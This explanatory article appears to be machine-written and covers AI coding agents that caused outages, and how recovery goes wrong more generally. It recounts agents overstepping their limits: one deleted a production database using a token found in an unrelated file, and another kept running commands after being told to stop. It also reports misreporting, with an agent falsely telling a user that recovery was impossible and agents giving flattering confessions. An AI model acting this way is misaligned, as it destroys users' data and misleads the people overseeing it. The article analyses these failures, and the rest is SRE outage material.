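# How AI agents should behave during incident recovery after causing a failure

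## Incidents, recovery and the agent that caused the failure

Incident recovery is the work of returning a computer system to normal after an incident, which is an unplanned disruption or loss that needs an immediate response. The usual causes are hardware faults, software bugs and human error. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents became another cause. An agent here is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools that read or change real systems. Some agents have deleted data, misconfigured services or taken them offline. The agent is often still running when the failure is discovered, so what it does next matters a good deal.

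### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software where developers try changes before customers see them. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

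The founder, Jer Crane, described the incident on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that the agent ran into a credential mismatch (login details that did not match) and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that authorizes a program to use another service, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's systems carried it out with no confirmation step. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database, the live one that customers depended on, along with the backups that Railway kept on the same volume.

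When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it wrote what he called a confession. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked or read Railway's documentation, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies, his customers, rebuild bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment histories. He restored the newest backup he could reach, which was three months old. By the time he published his post, more than 30 hours after the deletion, the companies could work again, but the reservations and new signups from those three months were missing.

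Many early reports leave out the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* treated months of customer data as wiped out, and a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), gives the outcome as a 30-hour outage with significant data loss. Later accounts by both companies correct this. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that Crane announced the recovery of the data on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) dates the announcement to Monday 27 April and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the customer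 as "back up with all their data". As far as either company has reported, then, the loss lasted two to three days. The 30-hour figure is the time that had passed when Crane began to write. Some service had returned before then, and the missing records were restored later.

Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said Railway restored the data within 30 minutes, which Cooper counted from when he and Crane connected. But Crane had tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and for more than a day Railway could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Most of the delay seems to have gone into finding out that the data still existed and getting the right person to retrieve it.

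Railway kept "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer had set up their own, but there were good reasons to think that no backup existed. Railway had written in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. When a customer who lost a volume on 13 April asked for help on the company's forum, in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, was immediate and permanent. (Customers had 48 hours to undo deletions made through the web dashboard.) Abdelwahab explains that the agent's request set off a cascading delete, in which removing one record removes the records attached to it, and this made the backups look unavailable in the interface. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay.

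The two companies still describe the token differently. Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds that already existed, including tokens limited to a single project, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token had far more power than its job required, which is the point that matters for recovery.

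### How an agent works

An agent consists of a language model, which takes in text and produces text, and a program around it, often called a harness. The harness gives the model a list of tools for tasks such as running terminal commands, editing files and querying databases. When the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the result to the text. The model then reads everything again and produces the next step, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer or someone stops it. An agent with only a terminal can still act on many systems. The PocketOS deletion was a one-line terminal command, and a similar command could have gone to any service whose token was on the same machine.

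What an agent can do depends on its permissions, which are set outside the model, in accounts, tokens and harness settings. Written instructions are just more text for the model to read, and although it usually follows them, nothing forces it to. PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in its project configuration, on top of Cursor's own. Crane concluded that such prompts are "advisory, not enforcing", which is hard to dispute given the facts of his case.

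A model's context is the text it reads at each step, including the instructions, the files the agent has opened, the commands it has run and their output. It holds all the agent's information about the current job beyond its general training, and it is lost when the session ends. A new session starts from the same model without that information, unless someone has saved notes or a log for it to read. Long sessions can also lose material, because a context has a maximum size and many harnesses summarise the older parts to make room.

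Suppose an agent deletes a database, and the user then closes the window and opens a new one. The second agent has the same name and abilities, but it knows no more about the deletion than an engineer who has just arrived. The first agent's reasoning, actions and tool results survive only in the trace, if the harness kept it, and the second agent can use the trace only if someone provides it.

### The stages of an incident

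Engineers divide an incident into stages, though the names vary by company. Detection is when a person or a monitoring system notices that something is wrong. Mitigation reduces the harm before anyone has found or fixed the cause. Repair removes the fault. Verification confirms that the repair worked by inspecting the system itself, because a command that finishes without an error may still have done the wrong thing. The postmortem is the written analysis afterwards. Real incidents move back and forth between these stages, and if verification fails, responders return to repair.

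In the PocketOS case, the three-month-old backup and the day spent piecing bookings together from Stripe and email were mitigation. They let rental desks open but did not bring back the lost database. The repair came when Railway restored the recent data and, in a wider sense, when it changed its API so that the same request could no longer do the same damage. Comparing the restored bookings with Stripe's payment records would be one way to verify the restoration. Abdelwahab's article is the closest thing to a public postmortem from Railway, though it also advertises the company's own agent and other products.

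People can easily mistake mitigation for repair because the complaints stop, but mitigation can also make the repair harder. Once PocketOS was running on old data, its newest customers were missing from the database, though Stripe kept billing them. Crane expected weeks of work to reconcile Stripe with the database. Any bookings that rental companies entered into the old copy over the weekend would also be missing from the database that Railway later recovered, and somebody would have to merge them.

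Recovering service is also different from recovering data. Service has recovered when users can do their work again, and data has recovered when the records are there and correct. PocketOS restored service well before it recovered its data. Other companies never recover all of their data. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reports on an agent running Claude Opus 5 that mistook a production environment for a test one and destroyed the database, after which the backups saved only part of the data. A service can also be down for hours without losing any data. An agent that announces "everything is restored" because the website is back may therefore be wrong about the records behind it.

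### Cause, responder and witness

When a person's change breaks a service, the company can usually have someone else take over the response and later ask whoever made the change what happened. When an agent causes the failure, the same session tends to be the first one able to respond and the one with the fullest account of what happened, and these roles interfere with each other.

Part of the problem is that agents can do damage faster than people can intervene. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported that an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. That is well over 400 files a second, so a user who needs five seconds to understand what is on the screen loses another 2,000. At PocketOS, nobody had time to intervene. An agent that caused a failure would attempt recovery at the same pace.

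The failure also leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. The token still worked after the agent deleted the volume, and by Abdelwahab's description it gave access to everything in the account, across every workspace. Until somebody revoked the token or stopped the session, the agent's next action would still have a very large blast radius, which is the engineering term for everything an action could damage if it goes wrong.

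A failure does not automatically correct the false belief that led to it. A false belief here means something untrue about the system that the agent's context contains or its output assumes, and that later steps build on. If the PocketOS agent did take the volume for a staging resource, as it wrote afterwards, the deletion was a sensible step given that belief. An agent that still confuses production with staging could load test data over whatever is left of the real data and report success. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that, while trying to undo an earlier error, mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

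Abdelwahab generalises from cases like these that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent "tends to keep going" and sometimes makes things worse. He gives no figures, his employer had an interest in blaming the agent, and people don't always stop and ask for help either. Still, his claim fits some of the record. Crane recalls a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user told the agent not to run anything, and the agent acknowledged the instruction but kept running commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly admitted a critical bug. The PocketOS deletion also began as an attempt to fix something else. But Crane mentions no further damage by his agent after the nine-second deletion, and the agent in Antipov's report named its own fault. News stories can't show how common either behaviour is because they select for disasters. A study that collected 547 safety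 failures by coding agents has the same limitation, since it starts from failures.

There is still a real case for letting the agent respond. It already has the exact command, the identifier of the deleted volume and the time of the deletion in its context, and it can read logs much faster than an engineer who first has to ask what happened. The minutes this saves matter during an outage, but how much they help depends on whether the agent understands the system correctly. The failure it just caused is some evidence that it doesn't.

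The agent's judgement of what can still be saved needs the same caution. In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, an investor, during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that the agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, a return to an earlier version, was impossible and that the data was gone for good. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got the data back. People can make the same mistake, and Railway's documentation and one of its employees had also described API deletions as final. When an agent wrongly says that recovery is impossible, a user who can't judge the claim may see no reason to try.

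Crane presented the confession as the agent "on the record", and parts of it can be checked, because the request is in Railway's logs and Crane knows what he asked for. The agent's statement that it *guessed* is weaker evidence, because it describes the model's own reasoning after the fact. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation, and that earlier studies have found agents inclined to please the user. Crane was an angry customer when he questioned the agent, and its answer gave him everything he could have wanted. The agent may even have admitted too much. It said it had violated every principle it was given, but the system rule it quoted against itself forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and the agent had run none of those. It argued,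 reasonably, that deleting a volume was far worse than the forbidden commands.

If Crane had closed the session before asking, the reply would have been worth even less, because a new session could have written an equally fluent apology with no access to the events. The trace is better evidence than either reply, since the harness records the commands and their results as they happen, regardless of what the model writes later.

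Guidance for an agent in this position has to come mostly from neighbouring fields. Engineers in site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large computer services running, have long experience of deciding who should direct a response and what responders should do first. Research on outages covers what happens when the response itself goes wrong. Both fields assume human responders, who can be slow and tired but who, unlike some agents, remember their mistakes after a session ends. AI developers have also published rules of conduct for their models, which are written with agents in mind. The outage research is most relevant to an agent that is about to attempt a fix, because experienced engineers with good tools have often made a failure worse by trying to end it.

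## How recovery attempts cause second outages

When an engineer restarts a crashed service, client programs are already resending requests, unfinished work is piling up in queues, and automatic tools are replacing machines or copying data in response to the crash. If all of this reaches the repaired service at once, the service can fail again, even if the repair was correct. This is a secondary outage, a further failure that the recovery attempt causes or prolongs. In October 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, fixed the original fault behind a large outage in less than three hours, but customers had problems for almost twelve more.

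### Where the extra load comes from

Retries are the most common cause of second outages. A program that sends a request over a network sends it again if no answer arrives within a set time, called the timeout. This is sensible when a single message has been lost, but when the server is slow because it is overloaded, every retry adds to its work. Some of that extra work is useless. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that spends its time acknowledging retries of requests it has already served, while new requests wait behind them.

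Retries multiply when services call one another in a chain. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit on the number of attempts that reach the last service for each original request. If each attempt fails with probability p, each service retries up to n times, and there are d services in the chain, the limit is

((1 − pⁿ⁺¹) / (1 − p))ᵈ

With three services and three retries each, this comes to 2.85 attempts when 30% of attempts fail and 6.59 when half fail. As p approaches 1, the part inside the outer brackets approaches n + 1, so in a complete failure one user click can turn into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 attempts. Retries therefore multiply most when the last service is least able to handle them.

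Clients that lose a server at the same moment tend to return at the same moment, which engineers call a thundering herd. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a study of switching between AI model providers, reports one from its own tests: the switching software crashed and the fallback provider stayed locked out. The paper illustrates the mechanism with 100 requests that move together to a provider accepting 15 a minute. The provider rejects about 85 of them. If each of those retries every two seconds, the provider receives some 2,500 attempts a minute, and the quota never resets.

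Restarting a cache causes a different kind of surge. A cache keeps copies of recent answers so that most requests never reach the database behind it, and a restart often empties it. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. A cache that answers 90% of requests lets the service handle 3,000 a second. If the cache is emptied, all 3,000 go to the database, which times out. Only successful answers can refill the cache, so it stays empty.

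A recovering service also has to process the backlog of jobs and messages that could not run during the outage, on top of its normal traffic. Google Cloud (2026) reported that after an outage in its us-west1 region in August 2026, live requests were working again by 10:22 a.m., but several products took longer to recover because they were still processing their backlogs.

Automatic repair can compete with live traffic too. A database server that has been offline must copy the updates it missed, which takes up disk and network capacity on the servers that are also answering users. Huang and colleagues describe a 2017 incident with the database Cassandra in which engineers restarted servers one after another for maintenance. Each restart left the other servers with more work, and they also had to help the returning server catch up. The engineers had to turn a feature off before the servers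 could rejoin. *Failure Recovery*, a 2013 paper by Guo, McDirmid and colleagues at Microsoft, warns that recovery software can spread a small failure from machine to machine until the whole service is down. It proposes that engineers design such software around the medical maxim "first, do no harm".

### Metastable failure

In some systems, the extra load from these surges persists after the original fault is gone. Bronson and colleagues named this problem and described it in general terms in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021), using examples from Facebook. In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger overloads a system, and the overload then generates enough extra work to sustain itself after the trigger has disappeared. They called the mechanism that generates this work the sustaining effect.

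A simple model shows how this happens. Take a service that can handle C requests a second, with an ordinary load of L requests a second, whose clients retry each failed request r times. While the service is healthy, almost nothing fails and it receives about L. If every request is timing out, each one produces the original attempt plus r retries, so the service receives L(1 + r) attempts a second. The overload persists as long as

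L(1 + r) > C

Suppose a service can handle C = 1,000 requests a second, normally receives L = 600, and has clients that retry each failed request r = 2 times. It normally has capacity for another 400 requests a second. A fault then stops it from answering for a few minutes, and attempts climb to 600 × 3 = 1,800 a second. Once the fault is fixed, the service can handle 1,000 a second again, but 1,800 are still arriving. The queue grows, and answers arrive after clients have timed out, so the clients keep retrying.

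To end the overload by reducing traffic alone, an operator must bring the ordinary load below C / (1 + r), which is about 333 requests a second. That means rejecting nearly 45% of users' requests even though the original fault is gone. Limiting clients to one retry would not be enough, because they would still send 1,200 attempts a second. Disabling retries would reduce that to 600, and the service could recover without rejecting any users' requests.

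Below 333 requests a second, this service recovers from any temporary fault by itself. Between 333 and 1,000, it can run well for months and then fail to recover from a fault that lasts a minute. Huang and colleagues call this the vulnerable state. Most large services operate in it on purpose, since staying below the safe level would leave expensive hardware idle. Charapko (2024), one of Huang's co-authors, argues in conference slides that running in this state is acceptable if operators understand their workloads, design against triggers and protect the vulnerable parts.

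Huang and colleagues define the safe level more generally as capacity divided by two factors. The first is the largest multiple by which load can grow, which is 3 with two retries. If retries are unlimited, no level is safe. The second is the factor by which capacity shrinks under overload. At Twitter, they found a service in which long queues filled the memory, so the program spent more time on garbage collection (reclaiming unused memory) and less on requests, which made the queues longer. If this effect halved the capacity of the service in the example above, the safe level would fall from 333 to 167. During a load test at Twitter, engineers reduced the load three times, but the success rate stayed below its target for many minutes until they restarted the service.

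A temporary loss of capacity can trigger a lasting overload even without a surge in traffic. In an example from Huang and colleagues' slides, a system has a capacity of 1,000 and a load of 700. Interference from other programs cuts the capacity to 600, and retries double the load to 1,400. The system then stays overloaded even after its capacity returns to 1,000.

The model assumes that every attempt takes the same amount of work and that all attempts fail during the overload. It covers a single service rather than a chain, and its users neither leave nor retry by hand. It also leaves out how many requests the queue can hold, which can determine whether the server recovers. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a server that handles 10 requests a second, with an ordinary load of 5, a five-second timeout and five retries. The formula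 gives 5 × 6 = 30 attempts a second, three times the capacity. In the simulation, the load rose to 15 for ten minutes and then returned to 5. The server was still overloaded half an hour later when the queue could hold 150 requests, but it recovered when the queue could hold only 35.

The difference probably comes from how long requests wait. At 10 requests a second, a full queue of 150 means a 15-second wait, so the server works on requests whose clients have already given up. A full queue of 35 means a 3.5-second wait, so the requests that get in are still answered in time. The formula identifies services that could get stuck, but not all of them will. With the long queue, Isaacs and colleagues found the tipping point at about 40 requests in the queue and at least 30 more waiting to retry. An operator can watch both numbers during an incident.

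In other systems, even stopping all new traffic is not enough. Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Metastability*, built a small model of a server that handles three requests per round and has a queue that holds ten. Once the queue is full, the server completes three requests each round and clients resend three, so the queue stays full even when no new requests arrive. The server recovers only if the queue is emptied, which a restart often does. They also proved that, within their model, a metastable failure requires a feedback loop, though many systems with feedback loops never get stuck.

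Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) traced the underlying fault to the way components interact. Each component typically reacts in a way that makes sense by itself, but its reaction disturbs the other component. For example, a client resends its request because it has no answer, while the server works through its queue in order. The same explanation covers failures that don't look like overload. At a large gaming platform, a program that manages servers kept raising and lowering the number of active ones without settling. An agent attempting a repair is another such component, and a reaction that is reasonable given what it sees can still cause harm because of what the rest of the system is doing.

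Acting quickly can still help. Huang and colleagues show that the longer a trigger lasts, the more the load can grow, so engineers need to remove the trigger before the overload becomes self-sustaining. An agent that reverses its own bad configuration within seconds may prevent the second outage. Ten minutes later, the overload may continue despite the same reversal, and responders would then need to reduce load instead.

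### AWS, October 2025

The outage began in the systems that maintain the network address of DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, several copies of an automatic program were applying plans to update address records in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in place, but before it wrote the plan, a faster copy applied a later one, which the slow copy then overwrote. The faster copy's routine clean-up deleted the older plan as out of date, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers repaired it by hand.

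| Pacific time, 19–20 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:48 pm | DynamoDB's address disappears and programs can no longer connect |
| 12:38 am | Engineers identify the DNS record as the source |
| 2:25 am | Engineers finish restoring the DNS information; the system that manages physical servers then collapses under its own backlog |
| 4:14 am | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting parts of the server manager |
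| 5:28 am | New virtual machines start again, but a backlog of network settings has built up |
| 6:21 am | Delays in distributing network settings begin to grow |
| 6:52 am | Monitoring detects failing health checks on load balancers |
| 9:36 am | Engineers switch off automatic failover for the load balancers |
| 10:36 am | Network settings reach new machines at normal speed |
| 11:23 am | Engineers begin to relax the limits on requests |
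| 1:50 pm | EC2, the virtual machine service, is back to normal |
| 2:09 pm | Engineers switch automatic failover back on |
| 2:20 pm | The last container services recover, and AWS counts the event as over |

The second failure, in EC2, began after the first repair succeeded. EC2 runs virtual machines on physical servers. Each server must hold a lease, a temporary registration with a management system, and renew it every few minutes. Renewal depended on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned at 2:25, the management system tried to register servers across the whole region. It went into what AWS calls congestive collapse, because there were so many servers that registrations timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

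AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers tried several measures, which the summary does not list, before limiting incoming work and restarting selected machines at 4:14. The restarts emptied the queues, and about 75 minutes later every server had a lease.

New virtual machines could now start, but the system that gives each one its network settings had hours of delayed changes to process, so many machines came up without working connections. Load balancers, which spread traffic over a group of machines and test each machine's health, removed these machines when they failed a test and returned them when they passed the next one. The constant switching overloaded the health-check system. Its late results triggered automatic failover, which took healthy capacity out of service. Connection errors ended after engineers switched the failover off.

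Other automatic repairs made the outage worse. For Lambda, which runs short programs on demand, the failed health checks caused machines to be terminated when replacements were hard to start. Redshift, a data warehouse service, tried to replace machines whose credentials had expired and left some customers' clusters stuck halfway through the replacement. AWS finished restoring those clusters at 4:05 am on 21 October, well after the official end of the event.

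Recovery was impossible without restoring the DNS record, and nothing in the summary suggests that restoring it was a mistake. But AWS had no tested way to handle what would happen next. It has since promised to test the server manager's recovery process and to limit incoming network changes based on the length of the queue.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google diagnosed its outage of 12 June 2025 much faster, but the outage had a similar second stage. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the outage to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May, Google had added a feature to Service Control that could not handle blank fields. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, someone inserted a policy containing blank fields. Google's database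 copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing and restarting in every region.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. They had the new feature's off switch ready after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after 40. Smaller regions began to recover first. In some larger regions, including us-central1, many copies of Service Control restarted together and read from the same database table. This created what Google describes as a "herd effect", which overloaded the underlying infrastructure. Service Control had no random delay to spread out the restarts.

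Engineers slowed the startup of new copies and sent some of the traffic to other databases. Google writes that us-central1 took up to two hours and 40 minutes to resolve fully, but doesn't say when that period began. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* counts it from the fix, which would put the end at about 2:05 pm. Google's preliminary report, as copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), puts the end at 1:49 pm, an hour later than in every other region. With either end time, most of the outage in us-central1 came after the fix was in place.

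Testing a repair on a small part of a system first can miss problems that appear only at larger scale. Switching off the feature worked as intended everywhere, but the herd appeared only where enough copies restarted at once to exceed what the database could serve, so a test in a small region would not have revealed it. Google also could not tell customers much at first because its status page ran on the infrastructure that had failed. The first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

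*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) notes that cloud companies often run health checks and configuration updates on systems prone to retry storms. This is a weakness because responders need both during an incident.

### What studies of outages can show

Two well-documented cases are too few to show how often this happens. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and, together with the case from Twitter, described 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations and undetected bugs, made up about 45% of the triggers. The failures most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days. At least four of the 15 major AWS outages of the preceding decade were metastable failures. The reports were often vague, and the researchers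 marked several cases as only plausibly metastable. Metastable failures seem rare among all incidents but common among the worst ones.

Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016), in *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, studied 597 unplanned outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015, drawing on 1,247 news stories and public postmortems. They wanted to know why outages still happen when services keep spare copies of almost everything. Spare copies help only if the recovery process detects the failure and switches correctly to a spare that works.

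A Google outage on 20 October 2026 is a recent example. According to Google Cloud (2026), a data centre in Britain had two power feeds, batteries and generators, but one feed was disconnected for repairs. When the other failed, the controller detected voltage on the disconnected feed and did not start the generators, so the batteries ran out. Customers' work then moved automatically to neighbouring zones and overloaded them, which spread errors through the region even though only one zone had lost power.

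In *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail* (2017), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein suggested that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a manual intervention meant to fix a minor incident or unexpected behaviour by a part whose main purpose is reliability. He gave three examples from AWS. In February 2017, an engineer's work on a slow billing system led to an outage of the storage service S3. In 2015, healthy storage servers took themselves out of service under a protocol that Hochstein presumed was there for fault tolerance. The 2012 incident involved a memory leak in a program that monitored servers' health.

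Only the S3 outage began with a person trying to fix something, so the examples support the claim about reliability mechanisms better than the claim about manual repair. AWS's 2025 outage also supports the first claim, because it began with DNS automation that AWS had designed for resilience. The pattern Hochstein noticed also has a less worrying explanation. If automatic protection and quick manual fixes handle nearly all ordinary faults, the few large incidents that remain will tend to involve the protection or the fixes, even when both do far more good than harm.

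Public postmortems can't show how likely a particular repair is to make things worse, because they cover only outages. AWS promises a public summary only for events with "broad and significant customer impact". A restart that ends a minor problem in five minutes may be recorded only in an internal chat. Suppose a company's engineers intervene 1,000 times in a year, two of those interventions cause major outages, and the company has three major outages in total. Its postmortems would attribute two thirds of the outages to interventions, but they would leave out the other 998 interventions, all harmless and many of them useful. Studies based on public reports can describe how recovery goes wrong and what ended the outage, but they don't justify leaving a broken system alone.

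### Reducing load, returning gradually and spacing out retries

The most common remedy is load shedding, which means deliberately refusing or postponing some requests so that the rest can succeed. Responders used it in more than half of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied. It is hard to know how much to shed. In the worked example, cutting traffic from 600 to 400 requests a second would turn away a third of the users and achieve nothing, because 1,200 attempts a second would still arrive. Operators who don't know the threshold lose time on cuts that are too small and then resort to rebooting servers. The choice of which requests to refuse or postpone also matters. During its October outage, AWS postponed Lambda jobs that could wait so that users expecting an immediate answer could get one.

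Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues consider load shedding often unnecessary. In their simulation, the server could handle 35 requests per step and normally received 30, but a long enough surge still left it permanently overloaded. Putting retries in a separate queue and serving original requests first could prevent this without rejecting any requests. But that requires a design change, which a responder may be unable to make once the service is already overloaded.

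Once the service is healthy again, traffic has to return in stages. Suppose the operator in the example admits 300 requests a second for ten minutes and holds back the other 300. By the end, 180,000 requests are waiting. Under the normal load of 600 requests a second, the service has room for 400 more, so it needs at least seven and a half minutes to clear them. Releasing them all at once would be a new trigger. AWS took nearly two and a half hours, from 11:23 am to 1:50 pm, to remove its limits on EC2.

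In the British outage of October 2026, Google's data halls had power again at 8:20 am local time, but engineers did not start readmitting traffic until 11:45. Storage devices were still recovering from the sudden loss of power, and the responders chose not to restore services that would have made that recovery harder. Google acknowledges that some customers waited longer as a result, and says the choice was made to prevent data loss.

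The standard remedy for retries is exponential backoff with jitter. The client waits one second after the first failure, two after the second and four after the third, adding a random amount to each wait. The growing waits reduce the pressure on the server, and the randomness keeps clients that failed together from returning together. Google's Service Control lacked this, and *ContinuityBench* recommends it for its locked-out provider. But if every client eventually makes all of its retries and all of them fail, the average rate is still L(1 + r), by the formula above, so in a long overload the number of retries matters more than their timing.

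An engineer who restarts 200 copies of a service by hand works slowly enough to notice a problem by the tenth. An agent can issue dozens of commands a minute, or restart all 200 copies with a single command, and so create the kind of herd that overloaded Google's database. It could instead restart ten, check the error rate and the queues of whatever those copies depend on, and continue only if both are steady. The same caution applies to moving traffic elsewhere, since the spare region or provider may not have room for it.

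It is harder to say how long an agent should watch between steps. At AWS, DynamoDB was reachable again at 2:25 am, and a check of the database then would have passed while the server manager was collapsing. New machines were starting at 5:28, and the delays in their network settings became noticeable 53 minutes later. An agent that tested its own fix after ten seconds and reported success could have been wrong both times. The useful checks are on the systems that depend on the repaired one, and they have to continue for longer than a backlog takes to become noticeable.

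A good record on simpler faults is weak evidence that an agent can handle this kind. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested leading agents on 90 problems in live systems, including simulated metastable failures. The agents' abilities varied considerably with the kind of failure, and results differed by up to 40%.

An agent may not follow written rules, as at PocketOS, so companies can also use the harness to enforce a slower pace by capping changes per minute and adding the random delay to each retry. If a company runs many agents, the cap has to cover all of them together. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in AI services, lists one in which agents all retry at the same fixed interval during a provider's outage and together keep the provider from recovering. It recommends backoff with jitter and a shared circuit breaker, which stops all of the agents' calls when too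 many are failing.

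## Stopping changes and establishing the current state

Even a slow, careful repair does harm if the agent applies it to the wrong system. In the first minutes after a failure, the agent needs to notice that something is wrong, stop making changes, stop anything it has left running, and preserve the logs and any surviving copies of the data. It should inspect the damage only after these steps, using read-only operations. If its own scripts are still running during the inspection, its findings will be out of date before it finishes.

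Experienced people skip these steps too. In January 2017, engineers at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, deleted their production database while trying to repair its standby copy.

### GitLab's lost database, 2017

According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), the company's website ran on two database servers, a primary that handled all the traffic and a secondary that kept a running copy so that it could take over if the primary failed. At about 19:00 UTC on 31 January, the load on the database rose sharply. GitLab suspected spam, and later found that part of the load came from a background job deleting the account of one of its employees, whom a troll had reported for abuse.

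Around 23:00, the secondary fell so far behind that the primary had already discarded the change records needed to catch up. The engineers had to rebuild the secondary by hand, by deleting its data and copying everything again from the primary. One of them deleted the data and started the copying tool, which hung without any useful output. After a few tries, it reported an error about too few connections. The engineers raised that limit, found that the database would no longer restart, and lowered another setting to get it running. The tool still hung, which was normal because it waits silently until the primary begins to send data. A colleague who wasn't there that night knew this, but the explanation wasn't in GitLab's instructions.

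At about 23:30, an engineer suspected that the earlier attempts had left stray files on the secondary and tried to delete its data directory again, but the command ran on the primary. The engineer noticed and stopped it within a second or two, by which time about 300 GB had already been deleted. The team then looked for backups.

| Source of a copy | What the engineers found |
|---|---|
| Daily export to Amazon's storage service | Nothing. The export program was too old for the database and had been failing, and the mail server had rejected the warning emails |
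| Daily disk snapshots at Microsoft's Azure | GitLab had never switched them on for the database servers |
| The secondary database | An engineer had wiped it earlier that night |
| Snapshots that feed the staging environment | Two good ones, the newer about six hours old |

The six-hour-old snapshot existed only because an engineer had wanted fresh data for a test that afternoon. Copying it back from staging's slow disks took about 18 hours. GitLab estimates it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts.

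Running a command that prints the server's name would have prevented the second deletion, and GitLab later planned to make its command prompts show more clearly which machine an engineer is on. The first deletion wiped the secondary, which probably held several hours of work that the snapshot lacked, since by the postmortem's timeline it began to fall behind only at about 23:00. Wiping it was standard procedure and did no harm as long as the primary was healthy, but it left GitLab with one live copy of its data while people were typing deletion commands. If the engineer had instead renamed the old directory, disk space permitting, GitLab could have gone back to it.

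### Noticing the failure

The GitLab engineer noticed the mistake almost at once, which is not always possible. The *Data Integrity* chapter of Google's SRE handbook describes a Google Music clean-up program that began deleting the wrong songs a month before a user complained that tracks were skipping.

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents notice their own errors without being told. Each of its 73 tasks follows one feature of a real program through two to ten stages. The first stage might add a command that starts a job, and the second a command that starts a job and waits for it to finish, so a mistake in the first carries over into the second. Ten agents worked through the tasks, each in one continuous session per task. Hidden tests checked the code after every stage, but the researchers did not tell the agents the results or undo failed work.

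In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Every agent missed it at least 90% of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5, which completed the most features, missed it about as often as the rest. The agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. Detection therefore seems to be a bigger obstacle than repair, although the 50 errors they noticed were probably the more obvious ones.

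No alarm or user report of missing data alerted these agents to a problem, and they had been told to build the next part of the feature. The 94.9% figure is therefore a poor estimate for an obvious failure, such as a deleted database. It is more relevant to damage that is hard to notice, such as a script that updates the wrong customers' records or a configuration error that takes effect only at the next restart. To catch such damage, a company needs monitoring that doesn't depend on the agent suspecting a problem.

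An agent can treat some ordinary signs as a possible incident, such as a command that affected far more items than expected, the disappearance of something it read an hour ago, or errors from a system it has just changed. A user's objection is also a sign, even if the agent thinks the user is mistaken.

### Stopping

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, another chapter of the handbook, tells responders to limit the harm before looking for the root cause, while saving evidence such as logs. When an agent caused the failure, its own commands are a likely source of further harm and the easiest one to stop.

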